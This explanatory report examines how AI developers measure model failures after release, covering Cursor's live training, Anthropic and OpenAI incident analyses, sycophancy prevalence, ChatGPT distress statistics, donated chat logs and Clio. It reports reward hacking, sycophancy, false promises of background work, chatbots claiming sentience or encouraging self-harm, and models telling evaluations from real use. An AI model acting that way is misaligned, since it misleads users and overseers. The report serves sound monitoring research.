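Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The model can learn to exploit any part of the product that affects the reward. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to hide in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object, so each attempted hack shows developers a problem to fix.

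Cursor argues that "If our reward truly captures what users want", a higher reward means, by definition, a better model. Both evasions happened because the reward did not capture what users want. It is also unclear whether users exposed them. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions by monitoring the model, and its account includes a chart of how often Composer edited code, which could reveal the habit when the reward did not.

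Developers can monitor simulated training in the same way. While training Composer 2 in simulated coding environments, the Cursor Research Team saw the model start to write long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal instead of its other tools. The team added rewards to counter such habits. The advantage of live training is therefore less that it catches reward hacking than that it uses real people, whose reactions are hard to simulate.

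Users' reactions to code are very informative. A program that won't run annoys its user at once, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But a security hole can go unnoticed for months, and until someone finds it, the edit counts as one that the user kept. Wen and colleagues found that even people who test code can approve a faulty program. Cursor expects future models to work alone for hours before a user judges the finished result. That feedback will be rarer but should be a better measure of whether the work succeeded.

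Bad personal advice doesn't fail as visibly as a program that won't run, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic advice more highly. An advice chatbot retrained on live use, as Composer is, would be rewarded for flattery in every cycle, and hardly any users would report the problem. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on simulated users' approval, harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. Cursor completes a few cycles in less than a day, although one round of that experiment may have changed the model far more than one cycle changes Composer.

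### Three faults that no rater caused

Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers in August and September 2025 because of three faults in the systems that run them, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The faults had nothing to do with ratings. All three got through the checks Anthropic normally used before releasing a change to everyone, which were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and an early release to small "canary" groups.

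The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour two days later. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server once would probably reach it again on the next message. Some people therefore had a persistently bad experience while others saw nothing wrong.

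An overall score would miss the early stage, as an example with invented success rates shows. If Claude succeeds at 80% of tasks on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers overall success only to 79.92%. Detecting that drop takes about 3.9 million independent answers from before the fault and as many from after it. With 16% of requests misrouted, about 10,000 from each period are enough. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 290 answers from each, but someone would first have to suspect that the servers were the problem.

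A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. An earlier workaround had hidden this problem until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

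Anthropic says its evaluations failed to capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine. Rollout checks test the change a company is releasing, but this one caused harm by making a 24-day-old fault much worse.

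Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't look at many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Rolling back a change was quicker when staff knew which one to reverse. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that an upgrade to its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours before the company rolled it back. Sonnet 4 kept producing stray characters until 2 September, and Anthropic didn't finish correcting the routing on every platform until 18 September.

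Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on the live systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by the programmer Mike Hearn, who thought this leaned too heavily on evaluations and pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code. His criticism seems fair for the third fault. A test comparing the shortcut with the exact calculation might have caught it without anyone judging a conversation, provided the test ran under the conditions that triggered the bug. Such a test wouldn't work for sycophancy, because there is no exact calculation to compare an answer with.

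### Changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes, which affected different users at different times and together looked like a general decline.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the new setting was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users complained, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. This supports Cursor's view that programmers are demanding judges, since they objected to a setting that internal tests had favoured.

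The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. No test session without an hour's break could have shown the bug. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

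On 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. The tests it had chosen showed no loss, but it later ran a broader set in which one test showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) also describes an audit in which a user, Stella Laurenzo, examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from investigating code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the two describe similar symptoms. The audit measured Claude's behaviour rather than its user's approval, much as Cursor had by tracking edits.

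Anthropic promised soak periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for any later change that might make Claude less capable, and said more of its staff would use the same version as the public. It said users' reports had allowed it to find and fix the faults. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had also thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate earlier bugs. A flattering model would prompt fewer such reports, because people seldom complain about an answer they like. The access rules that Anthropic described in 2025 would also make those unreported conversations the hardest for its engineers to examine.

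## Monitoring conversations after release

Users mostly complain about answers that annoyed them, so to find harmful answers that users liked, a developer has to examine production traffic whether or not anyone has complained. The simplest way is to draw a random sample of conversations and have a grader label each one using a written definition of the bad behaviour. Because every conversation is equally likely to be selected, the share labelled bad estimates how common the behaviour is. When the behaviour is rare, though, the grader's mistakes can make this estimate badly wrong.

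Live samples also avoid a weakness of offline tests, which would overstate how well a model treats users if it behaved better whenever it recognised a test. Anthropic reports that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5, a model it assessed in 2026, appears largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, though Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Counting goblins

Counting words takes less work than grading answers. A program can search every answer for a word, which removes sampling error and grading mistakes, but someone first has to suspect that the word is worth searching for. For example, when OpenAI investigated the creature metaphors in ChatGPT, its first count depended on one employee's hunch.

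In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give a starting rate, so the words may still have been rare. Staff didn't find the result especially alarming.

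GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in mentions of goblins, and this time staff broke the count down by setting. Responses written under the optional Nerdy personality were 2.5% of the total but contained two thirds of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

The Nerdy personality's instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which explained some of its mentions of goblins. But a third of the mentions were in answers to people who had never chosen that personality, so the instructions could not explain those.

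Counts from production traffic show where a habit is common but not which part of training produced it, so staff turned to the training records. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The task has to be the same because a request for a fantasy story can produce goblins whatever the reward. The comparison pointed to the Nerdy reward, which scored answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, though that figure doesn't show how much higher.

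OpenAI doesn't explain who or what produced those scores. They could have come from a grader with a written description of the personality, a reward model trained on people's choices, or some other source. If a grader was responsible, rewriting its instructions might have fixed the problem. If people had liked the goblins, collecting more of the same ratings would have repeated it. The case is clear evidence that a reward can create an unwanted habit, but weaker evidence about human ratings.

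During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. A habit that spreads this way can still look confined to one setting. If mentions triple from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 under Nerdy, and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 elsewhere, the rate under Nerdy is still 100 times the rate elsewhere. A monitor that tracked only the ratio between settings would miss the increase.

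OpenAI thinks that fine-tuning data then reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for further training. Once the reward had made goblins more common in those answers, some of the answers that mentioned goblins became examples, and training on them made the model even more likely to mention goblins. The habit could then persist without the original reward. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. They also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate, which staff could not have learned from a word count alone.

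OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the problem returned even though the live count in March had given good reason to think it was over. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

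This recurrence supports OpenAI's explanation, because the Nerdy instructions can't have caused goblins in a model that never received them. Training the same model with and without the suspect reward would be a more direct test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing that. It describes the evidence for transfer as suggestive.

The goblins were unusually easy to count because the word itself marked them, but flattery has no such marker. A developer could count phrases such as "great question" or "you're absolutely right", but these are sometimes accurate. A model could also stop using both phrases and still endorse bad plans, so measuring flattery takes a grader that reads for meaning.

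### Answers, conversations and whole histories

A grader can read a single answer, a whole conversation or everything one person has discussed with the model for months. This choice changes the reported prevalence of failures even when the model's behaviour stays the same. If 1% of answers are sycophantic and the failures are independent, about 10% of ten-answer conversations contain at least one, and about 87% of people who have had 20 such conversations have received at least one. Real failures cluster in particular conversations and people, which would lower the last two figures, but whoever reports the results could still choose among very different numbers.

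The measured improvement also depends on how a failure is defined. On prompts representative of ChatGPT's production traffic, the fast version of GPT-5 had a 26% lower share of false claims than GPT-4o and gave 44% fewer answers with at least one major error. OpenAI used a grader with web access, which agreed with people 75% of the time about whether a claim was true. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader was usually better at spotting errors, so the human labels were imperfect too.

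Some failures become clear only over several messages. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, for eight turns in a row, instead of taking the obvious next step. Any one of these offers would have been polite on its own. In another conversation, the model promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before the model admitted that it couldn't do the work. A grader could see the contradiction by reading the whole conversation, but would need to know the product's limits to object to the first promise alone.

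Sometimes a mistake becomes obvious only when the user reports its effects. One person asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether it should empty cells or remove entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed rows, without asking which the person wanted or suggesting a backup. The user later reported that the data was gone.

Judging every answer in a 100-turn conversation separately, along with everything that came before it, requires a grader to read the equivalent of 5,050 turns, compared with 100 if it reads the conversation once. To reduce the reading, graders are often shown each answer with only a few preceding messages. This keeps the immediate context but hides any slow drift over a long conversation.

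Evidence can also be spread across separate conversations. A user may hint in one conversation that they want to hurt someone, then make a request in a later one that looks ordinary without that hint. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

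In tests that imitated high-risk situations across several conversations, the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistaken summary could affect how the model responds to someone in later conversations.

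User-level monitoring requires a record that follows a person from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's safety summaries are an example, though they are meant to change the model's answers rather than to measure how common a problem is, and they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Finding people who have slowly come to rely on a model's approval would take a much broader record of their private lives, and many of them would see nothing wrong with the recorded conversations.

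### Finding failures that have no name yet

Sheahan's method starts from users' reactions, whereas a grader with a written definition finds only what the definition covers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, quote the evidence and group similar cases. The models read only conversations that the user's settings allow OpenAI to use for improving its models, so they could miss a failure concentrated among people who opt out.

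Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. If 5% of other conversations contained a violation, about 10% of these would, so worsening mood is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove a violation. Users had apparently not noticed some of the problems.

To check the method, Sheahan used it to compare GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The reasoning models, given only the conversations, found that GPT-5's problems more often involved its tone, that it made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.1 was better at following instructions. These findings all matched public complaints or OpenAI's own tests. This suggests the method can detect large differences, but the comparison can't show how many unknown problems it misses. On a separate set of conversations with expert labels, GPT-5 was better than the older o3, and o3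 better than o1, at finding problems and judging how serious they were.

Monitoring can miss sycophancy that leaves users satisfied. Someone who hears that a soggy cereal cafe could succeed leaves the conversation in a better mood. Monitoring would detect the sycophancy mainly when the flattery failed or the user came back to complain about the consequences. A developer could also look for users who grow steadily more elated or certain, but many of them will have had good news or good help.

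Running reasoning models on every conversation is expensive, so it helps to select which conversations they process. OpenAI says its method for this, LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively"), combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for evaluating safety. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A logistic classifier converts this list into a probability, using the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model.

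A developer can search for a rare failure in repeated rounds. A reasoning model labels a few conversations, and the developer fits a classifier to the labels. The classifier scores the whole pool of conversations with very little compute. The reasoning model then labels some of the high-scoring conversations, and the developer uses the new labels to improve the classifier for the next round. A developer might collect hundreds of examples of the failure this way, while labeling the same number of randomly chosen conversations would find only a handful.

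The share of failures in such a sample is not a prevalence, because the developer went looking for them. In an invented example, a classifier picks out 10,000 suspicious conversations from a pool of a million. The reasoning model then reads 2,000 of those and 2,000 of the rest:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Bad among those read | Estimated bad in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
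| All others | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 |

Of the 4,000 conversations read, 201 are bad, or 5%. To estimate the prevalence in the whole pool, the developer weights each bad conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = (1/N) × sum of 1/π over the bad conversations read

where N is the size of the pool and π is the chance that the reasoning model would read that conversation. A suspicious conversation had one chance in five, so each bad one counts as 5. The others had one chance in 495, so the single bad one counts as 495. The total is 1,495 in a million, or 0.15%, about a thirty-fourth of the raw share. The principle is the same as in the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues applied to answers from an altered model.

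One conversation in the second group accounts for a third of that estimate. Without it, the estimate would be 0.10%, and with three such conversations it would be 0.25%. Reading more of the conversations that the classifier flags as suspicious would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the group it does not flag. A new kind of failure would probably fall in that group too, since the classifier was trained on old ones. If the developer had read no conversations from that group, no weighting could have made up for the missing data. When the classifier changes each round, each conversation's chance of being selected changes too, so the developer has to record those chances every round.

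OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on its test sets of difficult conversations don't represent average traffic. The examples are drawn from production data in which earlier models were not yet giving ideal responses. In some of the tests on self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals the user's intent. These sets are useful for comparing models on hard cases, and OpenAI continues to monitor the same categories after launch to learn how the model performs in live use.

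### Vulnerable users and bad answers

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate figures for users and messages:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
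| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The suicide row also uses two definitions. The figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If the shares were the same among the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, about 840,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million heightened attachment.

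The share of users is larger than the share of messages because one message in a week is enough to count a user. If the people with possible signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows the signs. Over a year, the share of users affected could range from 0.07%, if the same people appear every week, to about 3.6%, if different people appear each week. A developer planning help for them would want to know which is the case, but can't tell from the weekly figure.

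None of these figures measures how often the model answers badly. People have psychotic episodes whether or not they use ChatGPT, so the 0.07% would remain even if every reply they received were perfect. It could also rise because a product had attracted different users, without any change in the model. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues judged what happened in the exchange itself, and found severe potential for belief distortion in 0.076% of conversations. That percentage is close to the 0.07% by coincidence, since the two measure different things.

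Attachment is harder to separate from the model's behaviour, because a model can encourage it. A warm model that discouraged people from seeing their friends could increase the share of users who are attached to it, so a developer should watch for changes in that share after an update. The developer would still need a comparison group to tell whether the model had made people more attached or had attracted people who were already lonely.

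OpenAI judged responses against detailed descriptions of good and bad ones. It estimated that, relative to the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, its latest update reduced the share of failing responses by 65% in challenging mental-health conversations and by about 80% in conversations where users showed emotional reliance. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, it estimated that this share fell by 65% as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. These estimates come from production traffic, but they are relative, and OpenAI doesn't publish the underlying rates.

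The number of people who get a bad answer depends on the missing figure, the earlier failure rate. If 10% of replies to messages with signs of psychosis or mania used to fall short, a 65% cut leaves 3.5%. Such messages make up 0.01% of the total, so about 3.5 messages per million would now receive a poor reply, or 3,500 in a billion. If the earlier rate was 40%, the same cut would leave four times as many.

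OpenAI also tested the new model on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. Its grader judged 92% of the new model's answers acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5, an 89% fall in failures. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on 677 difficult cases found 39% fewer undesirable responses. The different baselines and cases may account for much of the gap between the two figures. Because both tests used difficult cases, neither figure measures the change that ordinary users experienced.

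The clinicians reached the same conclusion about a response 71 to 77% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from coin tosses, but they still disagreed about roughly a quarter of the time, and in those cases there is no settled standard for a grader to match. OpenAI also expects its definitions to change and warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. To check whether a trend is real, a developer would have to run the new grader on old conversations, which is possible only if it kept them.

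### How often live models flatter

OpenAI reported that sycophancy in live conversations fell by 69 to 75% between GPT-4o and the fast version of GPT-5, but it didn't publish either model's rate. Its figures on mental health have the same limitation.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a million conversations held in March and April 2026. Keeping only one per user left about 639,000, and a classifier identified roughly 38,000 of these as requests for advice on what to do in the user's own life. A grader then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. By this standard, 9% of the guidance conversations were sycophantic. That is about 0.5% of the 639,000 conversations, not counting any sycophancy outside personal guidance.

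Sampling one conversation per user stops a few heavy users from dominating the result, but it also gives someone who talks to Claude every day the same weight as someone who tried it once. If flattery is most common in daily users' conversations, the published rate understates how common it is across all conversations.

The rate of sycophancy was 9% overall, but 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations but a third of the sycophantic ones, and Anthropic chose them as the target for further training. All other subjects together, including spirituality, had a rate of about 7%.

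Differences like these make it risky to compare months or models by their overall rates. If relationships grew from 12% to 20% of guidance conversations and Claude behaved exactly as before on every subject, the overall sycophancy rate would rise from 9% to about 10.5%. A developer can avoid this false alarm by comparing the rate within each subject, or by recalculating both periods with the same mix of subjects. But unlike an A/B test, these comparisons don't assign users at random, so differences the developer hasn't adjusted for can still mislead it.

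Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. Making this comparison requires a grader that reads the whole conversation. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, especially when it has heard only one side of a story. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how sycophancy was defined. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that criterion if the user never challenges it.

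Pushback also explains little of why sycophancy is more common in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere. If pushback had the same effect on every subject, this difference would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point, but the actual gap is about 18 points. One-sided accounts, or people's wish to hear that a partner is in the wrong, probably matter more.

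The grader, Sonnet 4.5, was also a Claude model and may share some of the tendencies it was meant to detect. Staff checked a small number of its labels by hand, using conversations that people had sent in through the feedback button, and those people may not be typical users. The transcripts end when the user closes the chat, so Anthropic can't tell from them whether the advice changed anyone's mind or what the person did next.

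After further training on invented conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic on that subject as Opus 4.6. The test was deliberately hard. It gave the new model real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic, so the result doesn't mean that the rate in live use fell from 25% to 12.5%.

Later documents from both companies report progress, but their summaries give no comparable figure from live use. Anthropic says sycophancy was markedly lower in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. It also found a slight rise in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that monitored only flattery could count these responses as an improvement, because a model that disparages every plan never praises a bad one. The safety overview in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, doesn't mention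 sycophancy.

The published rates can't show which company's assistant flatters more. OpenAI sampled single answers, while Anthropic sampled whole conversations, which usually give a higher rate for the same behaviour. The companies also used different graders and definitions. A fair comparison would need to apply the same grader and definition to conversations on the same subjects.

### Logs that users donate

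Researchers outside the companies can't draw a random sample of production traffic, but they can ask people for their chat histories. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected those of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One participant believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Others thought they had made great discoveries in physics or brought a machine to life.

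Such records show patterns that a sample of short exchanges can't. All 19 people treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the histories the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. After a message from either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages, adjusting for how far it had already gone.

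Moore and colleagues accept that romantic messages might keep people talking, or that people who are already absorbed might both write them and talk for longer.

The histories contained 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or assisted it after 9.9%. There were also 82 messages with violent thoughts about other people. The paper reports in most places that the chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases, but in one place gives 17%. The lower figure may be a slip, because it nearly matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

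Google's Gemini 3 Flash did most of the labelling. It read each message along with the previous three and scored how well the message matched each of 28 descriptions, such as a claim that the user's ideas have cosmic importance. To check the labels, the researchers read 560 examples and agreed with the model on 77.9%. The model had flagged half of those examples, so the agreement rate doesn't generalize to the whole collection, where most descriptions rarely apply. The researchers also read all 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and all 133 flagged for violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 and 82 of them, respectively. This removed the false flags but could not find messages the model had missed.

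The study's larger limitation is how it recruited participants. Some answered an advertisement, others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred a few. The researchers then excluded chat histories that showed no sign of delusion. This selection guaranteed the finding that every participant had delusions, so the study can't estimate how common such cases are. It also leaves out people who deleted their records, never connected their troubles with a chatbot, or were too ill to volunteer.

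Selection also makes it hard to tell which of the chatbots' habits were harmful. The researchers report markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. The difference may come from averaging over people in one case and over messages in the other, since some participants wrote far more than the rest. Both shares are much higher than Anthropic's 9%, but the definition here is also much wider and includes summarising what the user said, which accounted for 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. If people who use chatbots just as heavily and stay well get equally sycophantic replies, sycophancy alone doesn't explain why these 19 came to harm.

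Public collections of conversations offer only a partial comparison. According to OpenAI, WildChat gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations with identifying details removed. People who know that strangers may read their chats have a reason to leave out the most intimate ones. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Comparing those records with the histories of equally heavy users who came to no harm would do more to separate cause from coincidence than another 19 donated histories. But only the companies hold both sets, and most of the people in them never agreed to let a researcher read their conversations.

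## Analysing usage without reading conversations

Even the company that holds the conversations has reasons not to read them. They contain private details, some would distress reviewers, and there are far too many for any team to read. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which Claude models read the conversations and most staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares the system with Google Trends, which shows what people search for in aggregate.

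### From conversations to named groups

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, either random or limited to a subject such as elections. It records several features, called facets, of each conversation. An ordinary program can count the turns, but facets such as what the user asked for require a small Claude model. The model's instructions limit each answer to two sentences and forbid names, locations and other proper nouns.

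Software then turns each answer into an embedding and groups the embeddings with the k-means algorithm. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Staff choose k, which can be in the thousands.

A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries picked at random from each group and 50 from just outside it to identify what sets the group apart, then writes a two-sentence description and a short title. Claude then sorts the groups into broader categories, level by level, until the top level is small enough to browse. Staff can colour a map of the groups by another facet, such as language or how often Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

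The question put to the first model limits what Clio can find. If the model is asked only what the user wanted, it will summarise the earlier loan conversation as something like "the user asked for comments on a repayment plan", whether Claude corrected the eight-year figure or congratulated the user on it. To find flattery, someone has to ask the model how Claude responded. That question can be open-ended, so Clio can still group similar responses that nobody has defined as a failure.

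### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues checked each step by hand. They read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety software, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main error was omitting some of the requests in long conversations on several subjects. They also checked 183 groups and found that about 3% of the conversations in each didn't clearly belong there.

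They also ran Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% to the right one of 20 subjects, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because Claude was evasive about them. These results support using Clio to measure what people commonly talk about. But the 20 subjects averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test gives little evidence of whether Clio would notice a subject with only ten.

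Clio has four privacy safeguards. The first model leaves private information out of its summaries. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that names the groups is also instructed to leave out private details, and a final model removes any description that still contains them. The researchers count as private anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

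In a test of the safeguards, a model scored text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody). In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text scored 1 or 2. After the first step, about 1.5% of the summaries scored that low, and none of the final group descriptions scored below 4. On a separate set of 1,237 examples with fictional private details, the scoring model was right about 98% of the time.

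No private details were found in the final group descriptions, but there were far fewer descriptions than the 5,000 conversations they cover. With 100 conversations per group, as in the researchers' cost estimate, there would be only 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, finding no private details in 50 descriptions is consistent with a rate of up to 6%. The later safeguards are also needed, because if 1.5% of summaries contain private information, a random 50 will include at least one such summary 53% of the time. The model that names the groups will therefore often see details that it has to leave out.

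### Rare failures and minimum group sizes

Tamkin and colleagues recommend Clio for finding risks that nobody thought to test for, especially around launches. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and its safety team ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. The team used the results to refine its safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules.

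The successes described in detail all involve misuse by people. In one, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and found a coordinated operation. Grouping harmless-looking conversations could also expose a habit of the model, such as putting goblins into its metaphors, if staff started by asking about Claude's style.

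Minimum group sizes make rare failures harder to detect. *Clio* doesn't give its minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like these, uses 50 conversations as an example. In a sample of a million conversations, a failure would have to occur in at least one in 20,000 to reach 50. A failure that occurred in one in 100,000 would appear about ten times, and Clio would discard the group even if it put all ten together. A sample of 10 million would contain about 100 cases and cost roughly $4,900 to process at 2024 prices, which a large developer could afford.

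A larger sample doesn't help if the failure is scattered across subjects. k-means groups conversations by their overall meaning, so sycophantic answers about loans and illness may end up in separate groups, each with other conversations on the same subject. If 2% of the conversations in a group contain the failure, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 summaries used to name the group will mention it. Even if one does, the group's title will probably describe the other 49.

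Requiring a minimum number of accounts before reporting a pattern keeps staff from recognising individual users, but it can also hide failures concentrated in a few people. For example, five users who depend heavily on an assistant might have 200 harmful conversations between them. That pattern would pass a minimum of 50 conversations but not a minimum of 20 accounts, so staff wouldn't learn what the model is doing to those users.

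To get around this, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check for safety work, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. These runs, which include the launch monitoring, can therefore detect more than the published studies, but they are much less private. Tamkin and colleagues still warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. They don't publish the number of groups, because people planning coordinated abuse could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

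Anthropic has kept the design, renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun letting outside researchers use it (Anthropic, 2026). Its own researchers have also combined the tool with graders, because a percentage calculated over a million conversations doesn't need a minimum group size to protect any one person.

### Beliefs, values and actions

The most relevant study of this kind is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project might come to believe that a forest is degraded scrubland. They might instead see the forest correctly but adopt an assistant's view that the economy matters more. Or they might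 value the forest but submit a public comment written by an assistant that doesn't say so.

The researchers rated each conversation for its potential to cause these three problems, from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates:

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
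| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
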